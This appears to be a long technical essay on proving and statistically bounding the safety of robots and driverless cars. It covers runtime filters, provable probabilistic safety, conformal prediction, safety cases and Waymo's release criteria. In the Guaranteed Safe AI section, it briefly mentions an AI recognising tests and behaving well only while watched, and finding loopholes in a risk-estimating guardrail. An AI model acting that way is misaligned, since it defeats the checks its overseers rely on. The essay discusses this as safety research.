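Since nobody can prove that the policy itself is safe, engineers can put a runtime filter between it and the motors. The filter receives the policy's command u_p and sends on the command u that

minimises ‖u − u_p‖² among all u in U(s),

where s is the measured state of the robot and its surroundings, and U(s) is the set of commands that keep it within the safety limits. If the policy's command is already in U(s), it goes through unchanged. With the figures from the separation table, a policy that asks for 1 m/s when a person is 0.78 metres away gets 0.5 m/s. Engineers often define U(s) with a barrier function.

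The guarantee then holds whatever the policy does, even if the policy is badly trained or is responding to malicious text on a poster. It requires that the measured state be right to within the allowed error, that the robot respond to commands as the model assumes, and that U(s) never be empty. A fixed arm meets the last condition easily because it can always stop. But stopping may be the most dangerous command for a humanoid that is on a staircase or halfway through lifting a patient. The engineer has to prove that a safe way out exists from every state the filter allows, as Pek and Althoff did for cars by keeping a checked escape maneuver ready.

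The filter also can't act on anything missing from s. If s contains only positions, speeds and forces, the metal bowl is an object of a certain size moving at a permitted speed, and the filter lets the robot put it in the microwave. A child behind the sofa isn't in s either, unless a sensor detects the child.

Some designers therefore add a second AI model that reads the robot's plan and blocks dangerous steps. This can catch the bowl, but nobody can prove that it will, so the checker has to be tested like the policy. It may also miss the same dangers the policy misses. Suppose a policy proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 jobs. A checker that catches 90 percent of those proposals cuts the rate to one in 10,000. If both models learned from similar data and the checker catches only 20 percent of this policy's mistakes, the rate is one in 1,250. Some policies also go straight from images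 to movements without writing a plan, so there may be nothing for the checker to read.

Critics of present practice are right that filters and separation distances restrict a robot's movements but not its decisions, though they understate the value of these measures. A cap on speed and force prevents the injuries that a heavy machine can cause by hitting or crushing someone, and it does so in every home and with every software version, as long as the hardware stays the same.

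Makers can extend that kind of protection by limiting what a robot can do. A robot that can't switch on an oven can't start a fire with one, and a locked knife drawer is easier to verify than a network meant to tell toddlers from adults. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, argues that "the path to getting to the home is through industry." Factory work can test motors, balance and emergency stops over many hours, but it provides almost no experience of toddlers, pets or microwave ovens. The maker of a cooking robot will have to collect that evidence somewhere else.

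## Combining a proof with a statistical bound

The maker of a household robot can prove that its arm never exceeds a speed limit, but has to test most of what the robot decides to do. A single safety claim has to combine both kinds of evidence. He et al. propose a method for this called provable probabilistic safety. Engineers first prove that the machine is safe in every scenario within a chosen region. They then use statistics to put an upper limit on the risk from all other scenarios.

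### Splitting the scenarios

If Ω is the proved region, the two conditions are

f(x) = 0 for every x in Ω, and

P(x is outside Ω and the machine fails) < θ.

As before, f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and θ is the acceptable rate. Because the machine never fails inside Ω, the probability in the second condition is all of the remaining risk.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) splits the scenarios for an automatic emergency brake in this way. The car has three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera system uses machine learning and has no guarantee. The car acts on the median of the three readings. If the true distance is 40 metres and the radar reads 39.5, the laser 40.6 and the camera 90, the median is 40.6. When two of the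 readings are within a metre of the true distance, the median must be too, however wrong the camera is.

So the engineers can prove that the distance estimate is accurate for wide vehicles in clear air, and test only the other conditions. Suppose those conditions make up a tenth of all encounters. If 3,000 tests in them produce no excessive error, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of excessive errors of one in 1,000 in those conditions, or one in 10,000 over all encounters. If the 3,000 tests were spread over all conditions instead, the overall bound would be one in 1,000. Vin and colleagues report that, for the brake and for a drone, their method gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same amount of computation. They assume that the sensor makers' guarantees are correct, so the result might not hold if a radar didn't meet its specification.

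### Deriving the bound

Engineers usually estimate the risk outside Ω in simulation, where both the machine and its surroundings differ somewhat from the real ones. Let R(car, traffic) be the probability that a scenario falls outside Ω and ends in failure. The engineers want to know R for the real car in real traffic, but they can estimate it only for the simulated car in simulated traffic. He and colleagues' Theorem 1 gets from one to the other by changing one thing at a time:

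R(real car, real traffic) ≤ R(real car, simulated traffic) + Δ_env

R(real car, simulated traffic) ≤ R(simulated car, simulated traffic) + Δ_sys

R(simulated car, simulated traffic) ≤ q × k/n + Δ_samp

Here q is the probability that a simulated scenario falls outside Ω, n is the number of such scenarios the engineers run, and k is how many of those end in failure. Each Δ is the size of the difference between the two quantities on its line, so each line is true by definition. Putting the three together gives

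residual risk ≤ q × k/n + Δ_samp + Δ_sys + Δ_env.

If the right-hand side is below θ, the machine meets the claim.

He and colleagues leave the weight q out of Theorem 1 and introduce it only in their proof of Theorem 2. But q matters whenever all n scenarios come from outside Ω. If 1 percent of scenarios fall outside Ω and the car fails in one in 50,000 of those, the overall risk is one in five million. Without q the inequality would still hold, but Δ_samp would have to include the difference between those two rates, and no number of runs would shrink it to zero.

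The derivation only adds and subtracts the same quantities, so it doesn't establish how large any of the three errors is. Engineers have to find that out separately.

### A threshold of one in a million

Suppose θ is 10⁻⁶. The engineers simulate 100 million scenarios, drawn at the frequencies in their traffic model, and 20 end in failure, a share of 2 × 10⁻⁷. The 95 percent interval for the expected number of failures extends to 30.9, so the upper bound on the simulated risk is about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. That leaves about 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ for the two modelling errors.

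| Part of the bound | Failures per million scenarios |
|---|---|
| Observed failure share | 0.20 |
| Allowance for sampling error | 0.11 |
| Left for both modelling errors | 0.69 |
| Threshold | 1.00 |

If Ω covers 99 percent of scenarios, the proof lets the engineers get the same bound from one million runs outside Ω instead of 100 million runs. Twenty failures in a million, multiplied by q = 0.01, is again 2 × 10⁻⁷.

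Now suppose that on real roads a loose cable hangs across the lane at windscreen height in one scenario in a million, and that the car always drives into it. The real risk is then about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is over the threshold. The simulator contains no such cables, so its results are the same as before, however many scenarios the engineers run.

The engineers could look for missing hazards in recordings of real traffic. To show with 95 percent confidence that hazards missing from the simulator occur in fewer than 0.69 scenarios per million, they would need about 4.3 million recorded scenarios with no such hazard. Road testing would establish the whole claim with three million failure-free scenarios and no simulator. But human drivers can collect recordings without putting an untested car on the road, and the engineers can reuse the recordings for the next software version.

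### What the proved region changes

He and colleagues use Theorem 2 to argue that the proved region, Ω, reduces the total error. Their proof shows a reduction only in the sampling error and leaves the modelling errors, Δ_sys and Δ_env, unchanged. A scenario in which the machine never fails adds nothing to the failure rate, so it adds nothing to the modelling errors either, however badly the simulator estimates its frequency. The cable and all of the modelling error were outside Ω from the start.

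Larger samples reduce sampling error on average, but the proof claims that they do so in every case. Suppose the true failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per scenario. A sample of five million scenarios has a 37 percent chance of containing exactly one failure, which would make the estimate exactly right. A sample a hundred times as large will typically contain about 100 failures, give or take ten, so its estimate will usually be slightly wrong. This is a flaw in the proof's wording more than in the method, since engineers who report an upper bound don't rely on the error shrinking in every case.

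The first condition, that the real machine never fails inside Ω, is a more practical worry. Suppose the proof assumes a dry road, and the car's sensors determine whether a scenario counts as dry. If one "dry" scenario in a million has black ice and the car crashes, the risk rises by about 10⁻⁶, and none of the three errors includes it. If the engineers instead define Ω to contain only roads that really are dry, the black ice lies outside Ω, but they then have to simulate ice that the sensors don't detect and estimate how often it occurs.

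### How He and colleagues would measure the errors

He and colleagues describe their framework as a roadmap. They leave estimating each error to further research and suggest some starting points for it.

They suggest estimating the sampling error with the central limit theorem, which treats the average of many runs as normally distributed. They acknowledge that this gives an estimate, not a guaranteed bound. The method works badly when failures are very rare. If the sample contains no failures, the measured variation is zero, so the method would put the upper bound on the failure rate at zero. Exact binomial bounds avoid this problem, and importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed.

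One suggested way to measure the difference between the simulated and the real machine is to compare their control actions, such as how hard each one brakes in the same scenario. Engineers can also combine many simulations that need little computing with a smaller number of more realistic ones or with road tests, and use the more realistic results to correct the rest.

The proved region helps more here than Theorem 2 suggests. Suppose engineers pick scenarios at random from outside Ω, stage each one on a test track, and compare the outcome with the simulation. If the two never disagree in 3,000 tests, the disagreement rate outside Ω is below one in 1,000. Multiplying that rate by a q of 0.01 gives a bound on Δ_sys of 10⁻⁵, which is still about 14 times the room available in the example. Lowering the bound to 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ would take about 43,000 tests with no disagreement, compared with 4.3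 million if there were no proved region. A proof can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed to bound Δ_sys, even though it doesn't reduce Δ_sys itself. But 43,000 track tests would still be very expensive, and they would leave no room for errors in the traffic model.

The error in simulating the machine's surroundings is the hardest to limit. One proposed limit multiplies the number of scenarios in which the machine fails by the largest gap between any scenario's simulated and real probabilities. This limit is valid but may be too high to be useful. If a billion distinct scenarios lead to failure and the largest gap is only 10⁻¹², the limit is 10⁻³, a thousand times the threshold. He and colleagues also concede that the largest gap is likely to be among dangerous events, for which there is the least data. They hope that generative models trained on real recordings will reproduce traffic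 more faithfully. Where no recordings exist, they suggest using large language models to supply knowledge about, for example, what a robot arm's workspace usually contains. That may produce a sensible list of hazards, but it doesn't measure how often they occur, such as how often a toddler walks into a kitchen.

They mainly reply to such objections that the alternatives are worse. Quantitative risk assessment, which the food and shipping industries use, relies on expert judgement, and experts can arrive at different figures. Probabilistic model checking needs an explicit probability for every step the system and its surroundings might take, which nobody can write down for a city street. Under their proposal, developers can start with a modest threshold and a small proved region, and improve both as methods get better.

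These are fair points, but the bound is useful even before anyone can fill in every term, because it puts all the errors in the same unit. In the worked example, more simulation could remove at most about 0.1 of the one failure per million allowed, while 0.69 depends on how good the simulator is. A developer should therefore spend any extra money on recordings and track tests.

### How many samples other methods need

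Several other methods produce a probabilistic guarantee. In one from He and colleagues, engineers fit a simplified safety model to sampled scenarios and check that all N samples satisfy it. The confidence that fewer than a share ε of new scenarios will violate it is then 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. As with the commuter's rule, an ε of one in a million takes about three million safe samples for 95 percent confidence. The table shows what other methods need for the same bound and confidence.

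| Method | What it limits | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model checking, with no failures | the chance that a simulated run breaks a rule | 3 million |
| Scenario approach, fitting one number | the chance that a new case exceeds the fitted limit | 3 million |
| Scenario approach, fitting ten numbers | the same | 15.7 million |
| Conformal prediction | the chance that a prediction misses by more than its margin | 3 million |
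| Extreme value theory | the chance of an event more extreme than any on record | depends on the assumed shape of the tail |

### Statistical model checking

In statistical model checking, a computer simulates the system many times, a monitoring program checks each run against a precisely written rule, and a statistical formula uses the share of runs that obey the rule to bound the probability that a run will obey it. The method assumes that the simulated system behaves like the real one.

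The method is good at exposing design errors. *AS2FM* (2025) applies it to a model of an assembly robot to estimate the probability that the robot reacts correctly when a block falls from its gripper. The estimate was 0.499 because the robot's program did not continuously check whether it had dropped the block. After a change that made it keep checking, the estimate was 1. A finite number of runs can easily reveal a failure that happens about half the time, but a result of 1 can't exclude a very rare failure.

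Long simulations are slow, and engineers normally have to run new ones for each route. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) simulated four pieces of road separately: a straight, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout. They then combined the results to estimate how a neural network would drive on longer routes built from those pieces. To join a straight to an intersection, they gave more weight to the intersection runs that began with the speeds and positions cars have when they leave the straight.

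In 15 minutes, this method produced 14.6 times as many runs as simulating whole routes. Its combined estimates then differed by 0.029 on average from those it had given in a separate experiment with a fixed number of runs, compared with 0.039 for whole-route simulation. When both methods had the same total computing time for a route, they performed about equally. The method saves time by simulating the pieces in parallel and using the same runs for many routes.

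Combining results from separate pieces of road can also introduce errors where the pieces join. On one route with the curve, intersection and roundabout in random order, the probability of a sustained turn of the wheel was 0.31 in simulations of the whole route, but the combined estimate was 0.43. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute the difference to the car's state when it enters each new piece. If cars often enter the roundabout faster than in any of the separate roundabout runs, weighting those runs cannot make up for the missing ones. The team recommends the method for quick feedback early in development, where errors of a few percentage points are acceptable, but such errors are tens of thousands of times larger than a threshold of one in a million.

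The number of runs needed also depends on the formula. Pomalapally and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as a way to choose this number. It requires ln(40)/(2ε²) runs to estimate a probability to within ε with 95 percent confidence, which is about 18,000 runs for an error of one percentage point and 1.8 trillion for an error of one in a million. It requires so many because it has to hold for every probability, including those near one half, where chance variation is greatest. Exact binomial limits need far fewer runs for rare failures.

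### The scenario approach

The scenario approach lets engineers use samples to choose a design and still get a guarantee about new cases. Suppose an engineer measures 3,000 emergency stops on randomly chosen roads and takes the longest as the braking distance her car will assume. Choosing the number after seeing the data would normally invalidate a statistical test. But her distance is exceeded by more than one stop in 1,000 only if all 3,000 measured stops missed the longest 0.1 percent of possible stops, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. So with 95 percent confidence, at most one future stop in 1,000 will be longer.

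Fitting more numbers makes the design follow her particular sample more closely, so she needs more data. For d fitted numbers, the standard condition requires N to be large enough that a process with failure rate ε would have at most a 5 percent chance of producing fewer than d failures in N trials. With d = 1 this is the zero-failure formula. With d = 10, perhaps because the assumed braking distance also depends on speed, temperature and tyre wear, N has to be about 15.7/ε, or 15,700 stops for the same failure rate of one in 1,000.

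According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), the samples must be independent and come from the same distribution as future cases. The basic version also requires the optimisation problem to be convex, which roughly means that any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) first trains a controller and its safety certificate, a function similar to a barrier function, by any convenient method. It then uses linear programming to adjust part of the result so that the certificate's conditions hold at every sampled state. This scales better than dividing the state space into cells and checking each one.

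The method guarantees that the conditions hold in all but a very small set of states. The bound on the machine's risk follows only if they hold in every state, so the paper describes the method as allowing a small chance of violation. The share of trips that include a violation may be much larger than the share of states that violate the conditions. If one state in a million violates them and a trip passes through 10,000 states, up to one trip in 100 could include a violation.

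### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin around the output of any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can analyse. Suppose a robot has predicted the position of a worker's hand 99 times, engineers have measured each error, and the 95th smallest is 12 centimetres. If the next case is of the same kind as the previous 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being among the smallest 95, so a sphere with a 12-centimetre radius around the next predicted position will contain the hand with at least that probability.

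The argument works without any knowledge of the network or how its errors are distributed, but it assumes exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases would be just as likely in any other order. The 95 percent is an average over all the sets of 99 errors the engineers might have collected. A guarantee for the set they did collect takes more data, so the table gives three million cases instead of one million.

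*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) combines conformal prediction with a proof. Neural networks use camera images to predict where 13 of a person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds, and conformal prediction supplies a sphere around each one. The robot arm may make only movements it can stop before touching the space the body might occupy. The proof uses the same kind of induction that Pek and Althoff used for cars. The typical predicted space was 7.6 times smaller than under the standard assumption that a person may move at 2 m/s in any direction, so the robot can be less cautious.

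The team calculated an upper limit of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, with 99.999 percent confidence. This is just inside the limit of one per million hours for performance level d. It is the product of three numbers:

900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷.

The system makes 900,000 safety checks an hour. In at most 1.3 percent of them, at least one joint is outside its sphere. The last factor limits how often such a miss leads to a contact that the safety check fails to prevent. To estimate it, the team replayed the 436 faulty predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot, which produced four contacts.

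The result is therefore small mostly because the simulated person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If a worker were there for 23 minutes an hour and contacts rose in proportion, the limit would be about ten times higher and the robot would miss level d. The test data also came from only one person and the calibration data from half of another person's recordings, and the team left out all movements faster than 2 m/s. Even so, joints fell outside their spheres 1.6 times in 10,000, above the calibration target of one. Thumm and colleagues say that their figure holds under their test distribution and is necessary but not sufficient for level d, which also requires suitable hardware and protection against software faults.

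Exchangeability is the usual weak point with robots. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) points out that a robot's successive measurements resemble each other and that sensors drift and hardware wears, so the guarantee does not strictly hold after deployment. The robot's own behaviour can also break exchangeability. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with machines that adjust their safety margins and so change the situations they meet next. For example, if a car leaves a larger gap, more drivers will cut into it.

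If engineers can put an upper limit on how much conditions have changed, they can correct a statistical guarantee for the change. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) contains a theorem that a guarantee of 1 − α becomes 1 − α − ρ when the total variation distance between old and new conditions is at most ρ. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two conditions. The paper comes from a different field, but the theorem applies generally. With a 1 percent shift, a guarantee of at most one miss in 10,000 cases weakens to at most about one in 99. The same reasoning applies to Δ_env in He and colleagues' bound. Keeping Δ_env below 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ by limiting the total variation distance alone would require a simulator that matches the real frequency of every possible group of scenarios to within that amount.

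### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory needs fewer samples because it makes an assumption about events more extreme than any in the data. Under certain conditions, the largest of many independent measurements follows one of a small family of curves, whatever the distribution of the individual measurements. Hydrologists use these curves to estimate the height of a thousand-year flood from a much shorter record.

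For traffic, He and colleagues describe a version that uses post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. A value of zero or less means a crash. Engineers record the closest encounters, fit a curve to them and extend it to zero.

Suppose that in a year a fleet has 1,000 encounters closer than 1.5 seconds, 100 closer than one second and ten closer than half a second. The count falls tenfold with each half-second, so the simplest extrapolation is one crash a year. But the count of ten could easily have been five or 18 by chance. Extrapolating from the last two counts would then give one crash in four years with five, or more than three a year with 18. The estimate varies thirteenfold even if the assumed shape of the curve is right.

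The shape of the fitted curve is also questionable, because the extrapolation assumes that crashes come about in the same way as close encounters and are just more extreme. A driver or an automatic brake that reacts strongly in the last half-second makes crashes rarer than the curve predicts, and a failure to detect cyclists makes them more common. He and colleagues acknowledge that real data often fail to meet the theory's conditions and that errors in the fitted curve can distort the result. The method is most useful for comparing similar junctions or software versions, where crashes happen in roughly the same way.

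### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed proofs of safety for AI systems in general, including those without a body. Their framework requires a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The following-distance rule is a small example, in which the world model is two cars on a line, the specification is that they never touch, and the proof is the induction over braking distances.

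Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who worked on that proposal, also wants to limit the probability of harm from each action while the system is running. He argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that tests are only spot checks, and that an AI system might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. His proposed guardrail would consider many hypotheses about how the world works, look for one that is cautious but plausible given the evidence, and block the action if that hypothesis makes harm too likely.

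Suppose a robot is about to hand a mug to a child. It assigns a 90 percent probability to the drink being cold and 10 percent to it being scalding. A scalding drink would burn the child 30 percent of the time, so the average risk is 3 percent. A guardrail that counts the scalding drink as plausible would use the 30 percent figure instead, and would block the action if the limit were 5 percent. This protects the child when the robot is unsure, but it will also prevent the robot from handing over many cold drinks.

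Bengio lists this overcaution among the open problems. Others are the amount of computation needed to calculate the probabilities, turning a rule in ordinary language into something with a probability, and preventing the AI system from finding loopholes in the neural network that estimates the risk. The experiments so far used toy problems small enough for exact calculation. More computing power should improve the estimates, so the guardrail could get better as AI systems become more capable. But the limit holds only if the correct hypothesis is among those considered, so a robot with no hypothesis about bleach in drinking cups has the same problem as the simulator without cables.

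Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) raises a more basic objection. Proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world also requires accurate rules for how it behaves and accurate measurements of its present state. Dickson argues that nobody has either for most of the dangers people worry about, and that the best one can hope for is a guarantee about a rough approximation over a short time.

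Dickson is right about the limits, but a rough approximation over a short time can be enough for a machine that moves. The proof for a factory robot has to cover only the half-second it takes to stop. Pek and Althoff's cars check a few seconds at a time and always keep a backup plan that ends safely, so a series of short guarantees can cover a whole journey if the assumptions hold for each one. Dickson's objection is much stronger for harms that develop slowly or in ways that physics equations don't capture, such as the metal bowl in the microwave.

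Other critics doubt that a simple, proved gate can control a complex AI driver. They expect it either to restrict the car so much that it drives badly or to let through actions that nobody can prove safe. Defenders answer that critics expect a proof to solve every problem at once. Software without certain security flaws is worth having even though it can't stop an employee from giving a password to a stranger. The results for cars support the defenders on collisions with law-abiding traffic, but the critics' doubt remains where people don't follow the rules.

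Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, goes further and argues that safety in an open world cannot be proved. A proof would require the machine to recognise everything it doesn't understand, and nobody can guarantee that a neural network represents unfamiliar things differently from familiar ones. The monitor that checks for unfamiliar inputs in Thumm and colleagues' robot illustrates the difficulty. It could distinguish pictures of tigers from pictures of people almost perfectly, but it flagged only two of the 436 faulty predictions about human movement.

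Dietterich suggests keeping the proofs but speaking of "provable safety modulo assumptions", listing the assumptions openly, and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink them. In those terms, the car in the worked example fails less than once in a million scenarios, provided that it really never fails inside the proved region and that its two modelling errors add up to less than 0.69 per million. A team that used track tests and recordings to replace part of that 0.69 with a measured limit would make progress even if the car did not change.

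## Deciding on release and on each software update

Some assumptions stay unmeasured even when engineers combine proof with statistics as well as they can. The developer still has to decide whether to put the machine into service, and again whenever the software changes. For driverless cars, developers and a growing number of regulators base that decision on a safety case.

### Claim, argument, evidence and defeaters

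A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a driverless taxi has fewer serious crashes than human drivers in one city. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. One might be that the car avoids pedestrians who step into the road, and the evidence might be 10,000 simulated crossings without a collision.

A defeater is a fact that would make the argument fail even if the evidence is accurate. For example, every simulated pedestrian might walk at an adult's pace, or the developer might have tuned the software on the same 10,000 crossings used to test it. The developer has to look for such facts and answer each one with either more evidence (such as crossings by running children) or a narrower claim (such as one that excludes driving past schools when children arrive and leave). If a safety case includes a proof, each of the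 proof's assumptions is a possible defeater because it may be false.

UL 4600, an American standard that Philip Koopman helped write, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. It sets no passing score and requires no specific road test. Developers work through a long list of hazards and common mistakes, have an independent assessor check the case, and keep measuring whether the case's assumptions hold after release.

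ISO 21448 deals with harm from a system that works as designed, such as a neural network that misclassifies a white lorry as sky in a camera image. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) applies the standard to the safety argument for a car. That argument has to cover the residual risk in both known and unknown scenarios. Developers can test the known scenarios, but for the unknown ones they need indirect evidence, such as how often new kinds of situation still appear in recorded trips.

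General legal requirements cause a similar difficulty. A test can show whether a car stops at a red light, but no single test can show whether it meets a rule against causing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), the developer first has to identify which scenarios the rule covers, then show that the car handles them safely. If the developer misses a scenario, the car can pass every test and still break the rule.

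No standard settles how much evidence is enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found this a more basic problem than producing more test results. Participants reported no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria or to argue that a learned driving system is safe.

### Waymo's twelve readiness criteria

Waymo has published the criteria it uses for this decision. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve.

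| Criterion | What the company examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | what could go wrong in each part, and whether the remedies work |
| Cybersecurity | how an attacker could get in and what harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | whether each written requirement passes its checks |
| Collision avoidance testing | simulated conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
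| Predicted collision risk | expected crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | how often the car breaks traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones appear |
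| Conservative severity estimates | software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result |
| Risk management | each remaining risk above "very low" |
| Field safety | new hazards found in service |

The reference driver for collision avoidance can be a model of a sober, attentive person, which is a stricter comparison than the average human driver in Waymo's crash statistics.

Each method has an owner, who reports on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets, which the company sets before each evaluation so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

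The board weighs the criteria qualitatively rather than by formula because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into one number. A single failed indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked a whole deployment in the past. Qualitative judgment is a realistic response to the unmeasured errors in He and colleagues' bound, but it also means that two sensible boards could reach different decisions from the same reports.

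Outsiders can't check those decisions, because Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets. They say that Waymo compares its predicted crash rate with a human benchmark, but not how far below that benchmark the rate must be or with what confidence. They argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks once they have agreed on what to measure. They also say the criteria are not sufficient on their own, because they depend on other company processes.

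Until release, the results are predictions. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the company's crash data as the check on whether those predictions come true. They largely have for serious crashes. But the software with the school-bus fault reached the road three months after the criteria were published, even though the criteria cover traffic rules.

### Koopman's criticisms and the developers' replies

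Koopman (2024) argues that a low overall crash rate isn't enough to call a car safe. The car must also avoid negligent driving and must not shift risk from one group to another. For example, a fleet that cut total road deaths from 100 to 50 but raised pedestrian deaths from 10 to 20 would have shifted risk onto pedestrians. The newsletter essay *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* adds that reckless driving is unacceptable even if the car is skilled or lucky enough to avoid most crashes. Police apply the same principle when they fine a human driver for running a red light on an empty street.

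Favarò and colleagues reply that choosing between crash rates and good conduct is a "false choice". Waymo's criteria include both, with separate assessments of compliance with traffic rules and of behaviour near pedestrians. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether companies follow the principle of considering both, which is hard for outsiders to judge without knowing the targets.

In a 2023 presentation to San Francisco's transport authority, Koopman also accused companies of ignoring their own industry's safety standards. Favarò and colleagues draw on several of those standards, including UL's, but drawing on standards is weaker evidence than an outside assessor's finding that the company meets them.

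In a reply to a reader, Koopman writes that it will be years before anyone knows how safe robotaxis are at scale, and that the public will meanwhile compare them with human drivers one incident at a time. He concedes that this isn't ideal on purely utilitarian grounds, but expects society to demand it. He also calls Waymo's claims overstated and says they wouldn't apply to other companies anyway. He is plainly right about other companies. His charge of overstatement applies better to deaths, on which there is little data, than to the large reduction in serious crashes on city streets.

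### Releasing in stages

A company can limit the damage from a wrong decision by releasing the machine in a few places or for a limited number of miles, then expanding if nothing goes wrong. Waymo's board can cap the fleet's mileage, divide it among cities and exclude conditions such as dense fog.

Suppose earlier evidence puts the 95 percent upper bound on a car's serious-crash rate at one per million miles. At that rate, a stage of 100,000 miles would have 0.1 expected serious crashes, or about a 10 percent chance of at least one. If the bound came from three million comparable miles without a serious crash, it shrinks as more such miles accumulate, because the rule of three sets it at three divided by the number of miles. The last column gives the longest next stage that keeps expected serious crashes at or below 0.1 at the upper bound.

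| Total miles without a serious crash | Upper bound per million miles | Longest next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 million | 1.00 | 100,000 miles |
| 3.1 million | 0.97 | 103,000 miles |
| 6.0 million | 0.50 | 200,000 miles |
| 14.3 million | 0.21 | 480,000 miles |
| 30.0 million | 0.10 | 1,000,000 miles |

A crash-free stage lowers the bound only slightly, so each stage can be only about 3 percent longer than the last. Getting the bound down to 0.21, the human benchmark for Waymo's streets, takes 48 stages, or almost a year at one stage a week. A company would need only six stages if it accepted one expected crash per stage, assuming the true crash rate equaled the bound. The choice depends on how much risk to the public is acceptable, so the developer should not make it alone.

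Suppose a serious crash happens in the first stage. With one crash in 3.1 million miles, the upper bound rises to 4.74/3.1, or 1.53 per million miles. The next stage has to shrink to 65,000 miles, and the company needs another 1.64 million miles without a serious crash, in 21 stages, to get back to a bound of one per million.

The calculation treats all serious crashes alike. The company may reasonably carry on if another driver hit the car while it waited at a red light, but a single crash may be reason to stop altogether if the car drove into a pedestrian in daylight. The company should write down rules for such cases before the release, when there is no crash that anyone might want to explain away.

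Staging is most useful against serious faults that show up quickly. If a faulty release caused ten serious crashes per million miles, a fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would have about 40 in a week, while a 100,000-mile stage would have about one. The whole fleet covers that distance in roughly four hours, so to make the stage last a week, the company would have to limit the new software to one car in 40.

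However, a small stage can't reveal rare faults. Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, expects every tenfold increase in fleet size to turn more quirks into problems. A fault that appears once in ten million miles would show up about once in two years in a fleet driving 100,000 miles a week, but every two and a half weeks in Waymo's present fleet. With ten times as many cars, it would happen every other day. Some problems arise only when many cars are on the road at once, such as the surge of requests to Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut.

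### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same from one stage to the next. On Littlewood's cautious view, each software update resets the count of clean miles to zero, even if it fixes the cause of a crash.

He et al. accept that this applies to their own method. A single update can change the machine's behaviour enough to invalidate the old estimate of its modelling error, so engineers have to re-establish the guarantee each time. They suggest importance sampling to speed this up. The model of the surroundings needs work less often because most traffic and weather patterns change slowly. But they know of no solution to the update problem that is effective in practice.

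Road miles alone can't provide evidence fast enough to judge each software update. Waymo's fleet would have to drive for three and a half weeks without a serious crash to show that one version is below the human benchmark for serious crashes, and for about 68 weeks without a death to show the same for deaths. This evidence also arrives only after the whole fleet has the new version. Companies therefore rely on other checks before release.

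A regression test runs the new version through a fixed set of scenarios to see whether it still passes. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one that simulates each candidate release in a set of conflicts and counts collisions and serious injuries. Such a test catches a fault only if it shows up in the scenarios chosen earlier. Changes in one part of the software can cause trouble in another. For example, new predictions about other road users led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses, which a test would have missed if none of its scenarios included a stopped school bus.

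Engineers can replay past incidents to check whether the new version would have avoided a real crash or near miss, including ones that no engineer would have thought to simulate. But the people in a recording can't react to the new version, so if it brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded car behind may drive into it. Engineers can replace the recorded driver with a simulated one, but that brings back the simulation gap, because the simulated driver may not react as a real one would.

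Comparing the two versions directly lets a developer keep some of the old evidence. For any set of trips,

new crash rate ≤ old crash rate + rate of crashes that only the new version has.

Suppose road experience puts the old version's serious-crash rate below 0.03 per million miles. The developer then replays 100 million recorded miles, and the new version has no serious crash that the old one avoided. By the rule of three, the rate of these newly introduced crashes is also below 0.03, so the new version's total rate is below 0.06, well under the human benchmark of 0.21. Each bound holds with at least 95 percent confidence, so their sum holds with at least 90 percent. The comparison needs many miles too, but a computer can simulate them before release. The result assumes that the replay is faithful and that roads haven't changed since the recordings.

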